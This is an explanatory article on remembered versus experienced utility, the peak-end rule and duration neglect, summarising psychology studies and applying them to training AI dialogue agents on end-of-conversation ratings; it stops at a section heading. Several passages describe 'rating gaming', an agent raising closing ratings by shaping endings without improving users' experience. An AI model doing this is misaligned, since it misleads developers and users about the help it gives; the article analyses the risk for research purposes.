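# Remembered and experienced utility, and how agents can game ratings given at the end of an interaction

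## Three meanings of utility and two ways to ask for a rating

Remembered utility is how a person rates an episode, such as a holiday, a medical procedure or a conversation, once it is over. Experienced utility is how good or bad the episode felt as it happened, added up over its whole length. Psychologists who measured both in the 1990s found that they can differ. People sometimes look back kindly on something that hurt more than the alternative, or sourly on something they mostly enjoyed. The difference matters when someone's reward depends on the remembered rating. Voters judge an elected official at the end of a term, and developers of AI systems can ask users to rate a conversation when it closes, then train the system to obtain higher ratings.

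### Utility at a moment and over an episode

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists gradually dropped that sense and came to infer utility from choices, so whatever a person picks counts as having more utility for them than what they turned down. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Wakker and Sarin wanted to restore the older sense alongside the newer one. Most of the terms come from their 1997 paper, *Back to Bentham*, which separates how an episode feels, how a person later judges it, and how much it weighs in that person's choices.

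Underneath all three lies a smaller quantity, *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a person feels at one moment. It can be positive or negative, and it has a natural zero, the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Plot it against time and an episode becomes a curve. *Experienced utility* is the area under the curve, with any stretch below zero counting against the total. If u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the episode runs from 0 to T, then

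experienced utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

or, with one rating a minute, simply the sum of the ratings. Adding up moments this way takes some assumptions, for instance that a minute counts the same wherever in the episode it falls. Readers who go to the original should know that Kahneman and colleagues call this sum "total utility" and keep "experienced utility" as a family name for feelings reported either live or from memory.

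*Remembered utility* has no such formula. It is whatever verdict the person gives on the whole episode afterwards. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, regardless of how it feels. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he forgets this by the next morning. He is therefore indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility despite their very different experienced utility.

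The four kinds of utility can also differ in someone with a normal memory. In a public talk, *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) tells of a man who listened to a recording of a symphony, twenty minutes of glorious music with a dreadful screech at the very end, and said that the screech had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman commented that it had ruined only the memory. To use invented numbers on a scale from −10 to +10, suppose the music was worth +8 throughout and the screech lasted ten seconds at −9. Instant utility at the end is then −9. Experienced utility, in points times minutes, is 160 minus 1.5, less than 2 per cent below that of an undamaged recording of the same length. Remembered utility is poor, since he says the experience was ruined. If his wife loves the piece and wants to hear the disc again, he may well agree, in which case its decision utility, the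 weight it carries in his choice, is positive despite the bad memory.

### Asking during and asking afterwards

A doctor who presses on a sore spot and asks whether it hurts wants a report on the present moment. When the same doctor asks how the patient has been feeling lately, the patient has to look back. Kahneman uses these questions to introduce the "experiencing self", which answers the first, and the "remembering self", which answers the second, keeps score and maintains the story of a life. In the talk he called them "two very different entities", a phrase that is easy to take too literally, since the labels name two kinds of report from one person. *Living, and thinking about it*, by Kahneman and Riis, more soberly describes two perspectives on life.

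Kahneman and Riis also explain why the backward-looking report is harder to give. The person must recall past feelings accurately and then combine feelings spread over time into one sensible answer, while a report of present feeling requires neither step. The same distinction applies to scoring an agent's conduct. A *momentary rating* is a score for how things are going at one point, given at that point. A *closing rating* is a single score for the whole interaction, given when it ends.

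For short episodes, researchers can collect momentary ratings almost continuously. In the laboratory studies that Kahneman and colleagues review, people watching film clips gave ratings by moving a sliding knob, and people holding a hand in cold water used a "discomfort meter" running from 0 (no pain) to 14 (intolerable). Patients in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Constant questioning might change what people later remember, but Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which it had little or no effect on the overall rating people gave afterwards.

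People can't keep adjusting a knob for a week, so for longer periods researchers use *experience sampling*, in which a device prompts people at random times to say how they feel. The average answer estimates the average height of the curve, and multiplying it by the length of the episode estimates the area under the curve.

*What to Do on Spring Break* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) applied the method to an ordinary holiday. Forty-one students carried hand-held computers that beeped seven times a day. At each beep they rated ten emotions, such as joy and irritation, and how much they were enjoying the break. They also answered the same questions before the holiday, as predictions, and afterwards, from memory. About five weeks after the holiday they said whether they would take the same trip again, which is a rough stand-in for decision utility.

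The students remembered the break as more enjoyable than their answers at the time had suggested, but they also remembered more negative feeling. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the uneventful stretches, so both the good and the bad stand out more in memory. When the researchers put predictions, on-the-spot ratings and memories into one statistical model, only the memories directly predicted the wish to go again. Experience influenced that wish by shaping the memories, but had no separate effect in the model. Noise in the on-the-spot ratings probably doesn't explain this, since each student's figure averaged dozens of answers and was more reliable than the memory measure. But the study was small, and it measured whether students wanted to go again, not whether they booked a trip. Students who had earlier described the break fondly may also have said they wanted to go again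 just to sound consistent.

Experience sampling is expensive, burdens participants, and tends to miss brief or rare events. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman et al., 2004) offered the *day reconstruction method* as a cheaper substitute. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they report what they were doing, where and with whom, and how strongly they felt each of twelve feelings on a scale from 0 to 6. Researchers can then weight the feelings by how long each episode lasted. The main analysis covered 909 women who had worked the day before. They reported about 14 episodes each, averaging an hour, and took between 45 and 75 minutes to complete the questionnaire.

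These answers are still memories, though only a day old and recalled in pieces, so the case for the method depends on how well it matches the results of sampling. The women's reports of tiredness fell and then rose over the day, in a V, as did reports in an earlier sampling study. Most people would guess that tiredness builds steadily, so the V is hard to explain if the women were answering from general beliefs about their days. But the comparison used hourly averages from two different groups of people, so it cannot show that any one woman recalled her own day correctly.

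The study also gives a reason to be cautious about broad questions. In earlier surveys that asked people how much they enjoyed various activities in general, time with their children ranked highest. When the women in this study described particular episodes, childcare ranked only just above working, housework and commuting. Kahneman et al.'s explanation is that people answer the general question from what they believe about their children, but answer a question about yesterday by recalling an evening that may have gone badly. A closing rating concerns a specific, recent episode, but it is still one broad question about the whole episode. It is also by far the easiest of these measures to collect.

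### From a rating to a training signal

Developers who train AI systems on human judgement face the same choice of when to ask. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, and Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, give a compact account of it. First, people judge the system's replies. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements from the text alone, because training needs far more scores than people can supply. In the last step the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from where it started. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

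average of r(s, a) − γ · D(π, π₀)

where r(s, a) is the reward model's score for reply a, given the conversation s so far. D measures how far the replies of π have drifted from those of the original model π₀, and γ sets how heavily that drift counts. There is no term for how the user feels. The user's feelings enter only through the judgements that the reward model learned to predict.

RLHF usually uses a judgement of each reply, which is fairly close to a momentary rating. Lee and colleagues point out that rating each reply is awkward in real conversations, which can last half an hour or more and after which it is natural to ask for one overall score. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), which extends their method, lists therapy, education and companionship as settings where people tend to rate only the session. Both studies use the same 1,656 recorded video conversations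 between people, which averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each conversation, participants answered a question about how positive or negative they had felt "overall during your conversation". This question is about experienced utility, but the answers measure remembered utility because participants gave them afterwards.

A single rating then has to cover 159 turns. In a much shorter conversation, a user might give a 6 after three replies from an AI system. Each reply may have been worth 2. The first may have been worth 6 and the others nothing, or the first may have done harm (−3), the second helped a little (1) and the third rescued the conversation (8). All of these add up to 6, so the rating doesn't show how much each reply contributed. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. The crudest solution is to give every turn the score of the whole conversation,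 which rewards a bad reply along with the good ones around it. *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, similarly criticises common training methods for collapsing an entire dialogue into a single reward.

With many conversations the possibilities narrow. If one kind of reply keeps turning up in highly rated conversations, it probably helped. Lee and colleagues exploit this by fitting a reward model whose scores for the separate turns, added up, come as close as possible to the closing rating. For a conversation with rating R, the model should make

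(R − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))²

small on average, where the sum runs over the turns. Their best fit reduced this error by about 30 per cent compared with guessing the average rating every time, so most of what made one closing rating differ from another stayed unexplained.

They also tried the listener's facial expression as a momentary signal, scored 1 when a classifier detected a positive expression and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained only on these scores predicted the closing ratings far worse than the average guess did, with a squared error of 1,546 against 245. Much of that error could come from the difference in scale between a count of positive expressions and a survey rating, so it doesn't show that the two disagreed.

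Other papers score individual turns in different ways. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, a language model receives the transcript and the final score, then divides that score among one speaker's utterances. The training method in *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, uses a simulated user whose emotional state changes after every reply, and each change becomes the score for that reply. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes a sales agent with separate rewards for each turn and for the whole session. The turn reward covers such things as repetition, length and tone.

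Splitting a closing rating into a share for each reply treats the rating as a sum over turns. Experienced utility is a sum by definition, but remembered utility need not behave like one. If people follow the peak-end rule and judge a conversation mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, the shares can still add up to the rating, but each reply's share will depend partly on where it came in the conversation. Two replies that felt equally good to the user can then receive quite different scores.

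A rating given at the end of a conversation might measure the user's experience during the conversation, their view of it in retrospect, or a mixture of the two that depends on the wording and timing of the question. If developers train an agent to raise this rating, the agent might do so by serving the user better or by *rating gaming*, which means raising the rating without improving either the user's experience or the judgement they would make with the full record in front of them.

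## The peak-end rule and duration neglect

No formula defines remembered utility, but in the early 1990s Kahneman and several co-authors found a simple one that predicts it fairly well. Take the most intense moment and the last moment, and average them:

remembered utility ≈ ½ · u(peak) + ½ · u(end)

Here u is instant utility, and the peak is the moment furthest from neutral, which in a painful episode is the worst moment. This formula, called the *peak-end rule*, uses only the peak and the end, so the other moments and the length of the episode don't affect the result.

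The peak-end formula is approximate. People rate episodes on many different scales, so researchers check whether episodes with higher peak-end scores get higher ratings, without expecting the two numbers to match exactly. They weight the peak and the end equally for convenience, and they have defined "the end" as anything from the last ten seconds of a film clip to the last three minutes of a medical procedure.

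### What the formula predicts

The invented episodes below show how the peak-end score can differ from the total. Higher numbers mean more enjoyment in the conversations and more pain in the painful episodes.

| Episode | Felt moment by moment | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 40 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Conversation B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9 | 30 | 5 | 9 |
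| Shorter pain | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Longer pain | 8, 8, 8, 5 | 29 | 7.25 | 6.5 |

Conversation A is good until near the end, when it gets slightly worse. Its peak is 7 and its end is 5, for an average of 6. Conversation B is dull for four turns and then excellent for two, so its peak and its end are both 9. The user enjoyed A more in total, but the rule predicts a higher closing rating for B.

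The longer painful episode is the shorter one plus an extra moment of milder pain. Under the principle that psychologists call *temporal monotonicity*, adding pain to an episode can only make it worse, so the longer episode must be worse. Yet its peak-end score is lower, so the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as less bad. A plain average predicts the same, since it falls from 8 to 7.25. Someone who prefers the longer episode may be following the peak-end rule or may be averaging. The two conversations separate these possibilities, because the average favours A and the peak-end score favours B.

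Varey and Kahneman tested sequences of this kind on paper in an early experiment. Participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. They judged the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. Peak and end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their judgements, and length for a further 3 per cent. But judging a stranger's ratings is very different from judging one's own experience.

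### Film clips and cold water

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) then studied people's own feelings by showing 32 Berkeley students short films without a plot. Six test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times as long, and each student saw only one version. While watching, students rated their feelings from −7 to +7 with the sliding knob. After each clip, they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

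Tripling the length of the pleasant clips hardly changed the verdicts, which averaged 50 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones. The long unpleasant clips got worse verdicts than the short ones, with an average discomfort of 65 against 55, but this was because the students' feelings grew more negative as those clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for peak and end, the remaining correlation between length and verdict was 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones, where 0 means no relationship. *Duration neglect* means that length may change how people feel from moment to moment but has little or no further effect on their verdict.

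The peak-end score correlated with the verdicts at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone correlated more strongly (0.76), and the ending added almost nothing. This may be partly because Fredrickson and Kahneman had picked clips whose content stayed much the same throughout. The worst moment of an unpleasant clip and its last moment felt nearly alike, so their effects were hard to separate.

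One result looks like a direct violation of temporal monotonicity. Viewers rated the long version of a clip of waves breaking on a beach lower than the short version, 45 against 51, even though their average feelings stayed positive to the end. But only sixteen students saw each version, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

In a second study, 96 students watched the same clips without the knob, then ranked them to help the researchers put together the most pleasant or least unpleasant videotape for future viewers. Half the students learned of the ranking task only after seeing all the clips. For them, length was only slightly related to rank, at about 0.1 for both kinds of clip.

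Researchers disagreed about whether these rankings show neglect of length. Kahneman and two of his critics set out where they agreed and disagreed in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000). Ariely and Loewenstein suspected that the students had ignored length because they assumed the researchers would decide how long each clip should run. Kahneman called this a strained reading of the instructions, since the students did not know that other versions existed.

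In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked people which of two painful experiences they wanted to repeat, so the answer had consequences for them, unlike a ranking of films. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water for 90 seconds. The first 60 seconds were also at 14°C, and during the last 30 the researchers warmed the water to about 15°C without telling them, which most people find less painful but still unpleasant. Some students had the long trial first and others the short one. All of them expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

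Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. On the discomfort meter, both trials stood at about 8.4 out of 14 after one minute. During the extra 30 seconds, the reading fell by 2.65 on average, to about 5.7. If the one-minute reading is the peak, the average of peak and end is about 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one, so the rule predicts the majority's choice. It also predicts that students who felt more relief should be more likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose it. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose it, about what one would expect from people with no preference.

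Most students also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Seventeen correctly reported that it had lasted longer, nine reported no difference and six thought it had been shorter. Misjudging the length may therefore partly explain the preference for nearly half of the group. Most of those who knew the long trial had lasted longer didn't use that knowledge when choosing, and one was heard muttering, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues classed the preference as a mistake. They doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water.

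The discomfort meter might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it. The result was much the same, with 24 of 37 participants choosing the long trial.

### Painful medical procedures

Laboratory episodes last a minute or two, and volunteers can stop them. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up stones in the body, such as kidney stones. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged its total amount. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour, but patients remembered about as much total pain, on average, after a long examination as after a short one. Remembered pain had a correlation of only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, compared with 0.67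 with the peak-end score.

Shadmehr (2013), summarizing the study, reports that peak pain correlated with remembered pain at about 0.6 and end pain at about 0.4. These figures held for both procedures, even though colonoscopy tended to hurt more at the start and lithotripsy more towards the end. When researchers asked some of the patients again, after six months for colonoscopy and a year for lithotripsy, peak and end pain still predicted their answers, and the length of the procedure still didn't.

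The doctors who performed the colonoscopies judged them much as the patients did. Kahneman and colleagues report that doctors' ratings of their patients' overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own. When the doctors were asked whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted.

Most of the patients had received drugs, and Ariely and Loewenstein objected that some of those drugs distort the sense of time, which makes sedated patients unreliable judges of duration. Kahneman replied that the doctors, who had taken no drugs, neglected duration too. He added that the patients had to report their pain every 60 seconds, which regularly reminded them of passing time, and that their worst pain averaged 7.7 out of 10 despite the drugs. Ariely and Loewenstein were not fully persuaded, because they thought the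 doctors might have allowed for the drugs' effects when judging what their patients went through.

There is less evidence about patients' choices than about their ratings. About a month after the colonoscopy, interviewers asked 89 patients whether they would choose another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray if they needed a test in future. Ariely and colleagues report that the length of the first procedure made no difference to the answers. The peak-end score also explained little of the variation in them, at less than 4 per cent.

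The endings in this earlier evidence varied by accident, so a procedure that ended painfully may have differed in other ways from one that ended gently. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore changed the ending deliberately in a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually milder than what had come before. Doctors opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage, so the assignment could not influence how they did the rest of the examination. The patients never learned which group they were in.

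The longer procedure ended with less pain, 1.7 on a ten-point scale against 2.5, while peak pain was almost the same (8.0 and 8.1). The peak-end score therefore fell by a little under half a point. Patients' ratings of total discomfort fell by a similar amount, from 4.9 to 4.4, although the scales were not identical. The share of patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences fell from 14 to 8 per cent.

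The trial is a weaker example of "more pain, better memory" than the cold-water experiment. The procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average in the modified group. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives roughly 97 for that group and 99 for the other, so the measured total was no higher. The extra minute presumably added some discomfort for each patient, but too little to show against the ordinary variation between patients. The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory, but it doesn't show that people remember a clearly larger amount of pain as smaller.

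Redelmeier and colleagues wanted more people to come back for later examinations. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53 per cent of the modified group had another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the standard group. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. After adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the modified group (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 96 per cent).

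Adjusting was sensible because the standard group happened to contain more people who had already had a colonoscopy and more with abnormal findings, and both kinds of patient tend to return anyway. But the researchers chose the three adjustment factors by testing which ones predicted return in their own data, so the adjusted figure is less reliable than a comparison fixed in advance. Nearly all of the effect came from patients with few medical reasons to return. Among them, 43 per cent returned after the modified procedure and 32 per cent after the standard one. Some patients didn't need another examination, so not returning was not always a bad decision.

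Memory did seem to matter for behaviour. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst experience on the list, 45 per cent returned, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad. None of the pain measures taken during the procedure significantly predicted return. The spring-break study found the same pattern, but it relied on stated wishes, while the colonoscopy figures come from billing records.

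### Why a few moments stand in for the whole

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain these results using the novelist Milan Kundera's idea that memory works more like photography than film and keeps only a few pictures. A few photographs of an episode can show how bad the worst moment was, but not how long anything lasted. If memory worked like film, a person could replay the episode, and an hour of discomfort would take up more of the replay than ten minutes.

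The same contrast can be put in symbols. Suppose a person's verdict is a weighted sum of the moments,

verdict = Σ wₜ · u(t)

Experienced utility gives every moment a weight of 1, so a longer episode has more total weight. On the snapshot account, most moments get a weight of zero, and the weights add up to 1 however long the episode lasts. The peak-end rule is the special case in which the peak and the end each get a weight of one half. In their version of the snapshot account, Kahneman and colleagues propose that people form a "representative moment" and judge the whole episode by it. They compare this moment to a collage because it combines several instants and needn't match any one of them.

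In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman argued that people average when a question calls for a sum because averages come to mind more easily. A glance at a group of lines gives a good idea of their average length but little idea of their total length. He saw the same substitution in judgements that don't involve time. One survey asked households what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning, and the average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

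An experiment with dinnerware resembles the painful episodes in the table more closely. People offered an average of $33 for a set of 24 intact pieces. Other people offered an average of $23 for a set with the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, of which seven were intact and nine broken. The larger set had more usable pieces, but its average piece was worse. When people saw both sets together, they offered more for the larger one.

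A preference for averages over sums would explain why people neglect an episode's duration, but not why they judge it by its peak and end rather than by a typical moment. Fredrickson later took up this question in a review, *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2000). She calls the evidence for the rule "robust, but qualified" and turns to the personal meaning that particular moments carry. For instance, a peak may show people how much they can bear, and an ending shows them how things turned out.

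One of her earlier experiments fits this idea well. Participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions and then gave their overall impression of the relationship. Some believed that they had just had their last conversation, and their overall impressions closely matched how they had felt during it. Others expected to meet again another day, and their overall impressions did not show this match. Both groups had the final session equally fresh in memory, but it carried extra weight only for people who thought it was the ending.

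People can remember how long an experience lasted and still neglect its length when they rate it. The students in the film study guessed, on average, that the long clips lasted twice as long as the short ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore attributed the neglect to inattention, and expected length to affect ratings once something drew attention to it.

In later experiments, length did affect the ratings when the same person judged many episodes that differed systematically in length. But in the data Kahneman presented, ten more seconds of a very loud noise added about as much to the rated unpleasantness as ten more seconds of a quieter one, though the louder noise should have added more. His explanation is that people start from their usual impression, which ignores duration, and then adjust it slightly because they have noticed the length.

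### Three claims under one name

People often use "the peak-end rule" as shorthand for three claims: that the peak counts heavily, that the end counts heavily, and that duration does not count. Any of these could be true without the others, and different experiments support each one.

The evidence that the peak matters is correlational. In the film study, peak feeling predicted overall ratings even after Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the ending, and in the 1996 hospital study it predicted them better than the ending did. But none of the founding experiments changed only the peak. An early high point also sometimes seems not to count at all. In a study of simulated queues, Carmon and Kahneman found that people who joined an unusually short line felt hopeful for quite a while, then sharply disappointed when it hardly moved. Their overall ratings reflected only the disappointment.

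There is experimental evidence that the ending affects how people remember an experience. The cold-water study and the 2003 trial both changed the ending while leaving the peak almost unchanged, and people judged the experience more favorably. It is unclear whether the ending matters because it comes last, since a mild final stretch also lowers the average. In the 2003 trial, remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain over the whole procedure, 0.44 with peak pain, and 0.33 with pain in the final minutes. Redelmeier and colleagues give no figure for peak and end combined, so we can't tell from their data whether the peak-end rule predicts remembered discomfort better than a plain average does.

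The main evidence for the claim about duration comes from the near-zero correlations in the film and hospital studies. The most famous result, the choice of the longer cold-water trial, doesn't establish the claim. A student who added 0.03 points of badness for every second would rate the short trial at 8.4 + 1.8 = 10.2 and the long one at 7 + 2.7 = 9.7. This student would still pick the long trial, because the better ending outweighs the extra time. Ariely and colleagues, including Kahneman, all accept this point.

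They also agree that people care about duration when it is obvious. Someone choosing between five days at sea in a first-class cabin and two weeks in tourist class will weigh the length of the cruise against the comfort. Sometimes the wording of a question leads people to leave duration out. A patient asked how painful a colonoscopy was can properly describe the worst moment without mentioning how long the procedure took. The question "How was your conversation?" may have the same effect.

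Conversations A and B both have six turns, so duration neglect plays no part in B's higher score. The prediction depends entirely on the weight people give to the peak and the end, and it fails if they simply average all six turns. The well-known founding experiments provide limited evidence on this, because most of them compared the peak-end score with duration rather than with the average. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 174 results, found strong support for the rule, but it also found that the overall average predicted people's verdicts about as well.

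## Where the rule holds, and whether it holds for conversations with AI

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, the meta-analysis of 174 results, gives the broadest estimate of how well the peak-end rule works. Peak-end scores correlated with people's verdicts at 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and the correlation held across the conditions the researchers compared. Squaring it shows that peak and end account for about a third of the variation in remembered utility. An episode's first moment, least intense moment, trend and variability all predicted verdicts less well, and its length had almost no predictive value.

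The average did about as well as the peak and end, so someone forecasting how people will remember an ordinary holiday can use either. But a developer who trains an agent on ratings given at the end of a conversation needs to know which one those ratings follow, because the agent can influence how the conversation unfolds.

### Why correlations leave the question open

People who enjoy the best part of an episode and its ending have usually enjoyed the rest of it too. An invented example shows how closely the measures can overlap. Imagine many six-turn conversations in which each turn's score has two parts. One part is common to the whole conversation, perhaps because the user is in a good mood or the system knows the subject well. The other part belongs to that turn alone. If the common part has variance a and the separate part has variance b, then the average of any two turns, picked in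 advance, correlates with the average of all six at

√[(a + b/6) / (a + b/2)]

which is 0.88 when a and b are equal. Now suppose that users weigh all six turns equally and that their closing ratings correlate with the six-turn average at 0.58. Their ratings will also correlate with the two-turn score, at about 0.88 × 0.58 = 0.51, although nobody gave those two turns any special weight. Nobody can pick the peak in advance, so the figures for a real peak-end score would differ somewhat, but the overlap would remain.

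A fairer test puts the rival predictors into one equation:

verdict = α · average + β · peak + γ · end

If people give extra weight to the peak and the end, β and γ should stay above zero even with the average included. Researchers need a lot of data to test this, because when three predictors are correlated, small chance variations in the sample can shift the estimated weight from one to another.

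The difference matters when someone designs an episode to earn a good rating. Suppose an agent improves its last reply by three points without making it the best of the six. The average rises by half a point and the peak-end score by one and a half. If the agent instead improves a middle reply by three points, and that reply still isn't the best, the average again rises by half a point but the peak-end score doesn't change. Training would therefore favour strong endings if users follow the peak-end rule, and would reward improvements equally in every turn if they average. The developer can't learn which to expect from ordinary conversations, because good endings mostly come with good middles.

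### Whole days, small gifts and mixed feelings

Evidence for the rule comes from daily life as well as the laboratory. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed four experience-sampling studies in which 1,889 people reported their feelings about 70 times each. When these people later judged the whole period, they gave disproportionate weight to the most extreme and most recent experiences. The size of this effect depended on the wording of the question and on whether the researchers defined peaks and ends as single reports, days or weeks.

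The end of a conversation is also hard to define. If a user asks an AI system for a recipe, then for help with a difficult letter to a landlord, and then says goodbye, the end could be the goodbye, the last useful reply or the whole discussion of the letter, and each choice gives a different peak-end score.

Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, looked at whole days, which contain many good and bad episodes. The lowest point of the day was related to how people judged it afterwards, but the highest point and the last one were not. The last point may have been unrelated because the final episode of a day is often just whatever someone did before going to bed. Fredrickson's experiment with new acquaintances suggested that a final session carries extra weight when people see it as the ending of something, and they may not see watching television in the evening that way.

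The result also shows a gap in the formula, which counts only the moment furthest from neutral as the peak. If a conversation has one superb reply, worth +8, and one dreadful reply, worth −7, the formula uses the superb reply and leaves out the dreadful one. If people judge conversations as they judged their days in Miron-Shatz's study, the dreadful reply may matter more.

There are reasons to expect such an imbalance. People generally pay more attention to bad events than to good ones and remember them better, so the worst moment should stand out when someone judges how bad an episode was. Good moments blur together more easily, so someone judging how good an episode was may rely more on the ending, which is still fresh. The results for unpleasant clips in the film study, where the peak mattered far more than the ending, fit the first half of this account. For an AI system, the account would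 mean that avoiding one awful reply matters more than producing one brilliant reply, a difference that is lost when both are called the "peak".

The rule has also failed more plainly. It predicts that people who receive a very attractive small gift, such as a sweet, followed by a less attractive one will be less satisfied than people who receive only the first, because the second gift makes the ending worse. Researchers tried to replicate this result in three experiments and found little evidence of it in children or adults. Receiving two sweets may be too simple an episode to test how people summarise a long one, since people can remember both sweets and don't need a shortcut.

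### Does an ending count because it comes last?

Experiments published in 2016 reproduced several results that look like an end effect, but the researchers concluded that other processes caused them and that people don't give a moment extra weight merely because it is the last. The founding studies are compatible with this explanation because their milder endings also lowered the average pain.

Memory is another possible explanation. In *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences* (2015), Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues asked people to rate the pleasantness of lists of words. The ratings depended on where in the list a negative item appeared and on how easily people could recall the negative information. If people judge an episode by what comes to mind most easily, a recent moment has an advantage, but a striking early moment can have one too.

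The timing of the rating request therefore matters. *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies with 569 people, in which preferences depended both on when rewards came in a sequence and on when people had to evaluate it. Older research on memory and persuasion suggests that recent information influences people most when they judge immediately. A pop-up that appears as soon as a chat closes asks for that kind of immediate judgement. In a survey sent the next day, the last reply might carry less weight, and the same user might rate the same conversation differently.

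So there may be no fixed weight that people give to endings for developers to find. The weight could vary with the delay before the rating, whether the last turn reveals an outcome, and how memorable the earlier turns were. An agent trained on immediate ratings could still learn to produce good endings, because people only need to favor them under the conditions of its training.

### What "how good was it?" asks for

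Standard economic models of extended experiences add up the utility of each moment, giving later moments somewhat less weight. These models imply that a longer pleasant episode is better than a shorter one. In *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?* (2000), Ariely and Loewenstein questioned how generally people ignore duration. Among other things, they investigated the role of conversation, in which a person answering a question first has to work out what the questioner wants to know.

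Suppose a user enjoys two chats at a steady +6, one lasting 10 minutes and the other 40. In points times minutes, experienced utility is 60 for the first and 240 for the second, but the average is 6 for both. When asked how good each conversation was, the user can reasonably rate the average and give both chats four stars. This reading is natural on a five-star scale, since people give a short song and a long film the same number of stars without meaning that they got the same total enjoyment from each.

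On this reading, ignoring duration is not an error. It causes problems only if someone later treats the star rating as a measure of total experience, or if the rater uses the average to make a choice in which the total matters. The students who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial were choosing how much pain to have, so they can't defend the choice by saying they understood a question differently.

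However, interpreting ratings as averages doesn't justify every feature of the peak-end rule. In the earlier example, conversations A and B are equally long, but A has both a higher total and a higher average. A user who rates B higher because of its peak and ending is therefore judging by neither the total nor the average.

Extra weight on the ending is justified, however, if the rating question is read as being about the result. Someone who asks an AI system to find a bug may spend nine irritating turns on wrong guesses before the tenth fixes it. If the user is then asked "Did this help you?", the answer depends mostly on the tenth turn, and a high rating is accurate, though it indicates little about how the user felt along the way. The score alone doesn't show whether the user was reporting the outcome or had forgotten the irritation.

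Details of the rating form can also affect the ratings. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 crowdworkers score chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half of them also saw a reference reply that the researchers had given a score of 100. This group's ratings were closer to 100 and generally more consistent than the other workers' ratings. The consistency may have come from seeing the score of 100, so it isn't necessarily a sign of careful judgement.

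### Two experiments with older chatbots

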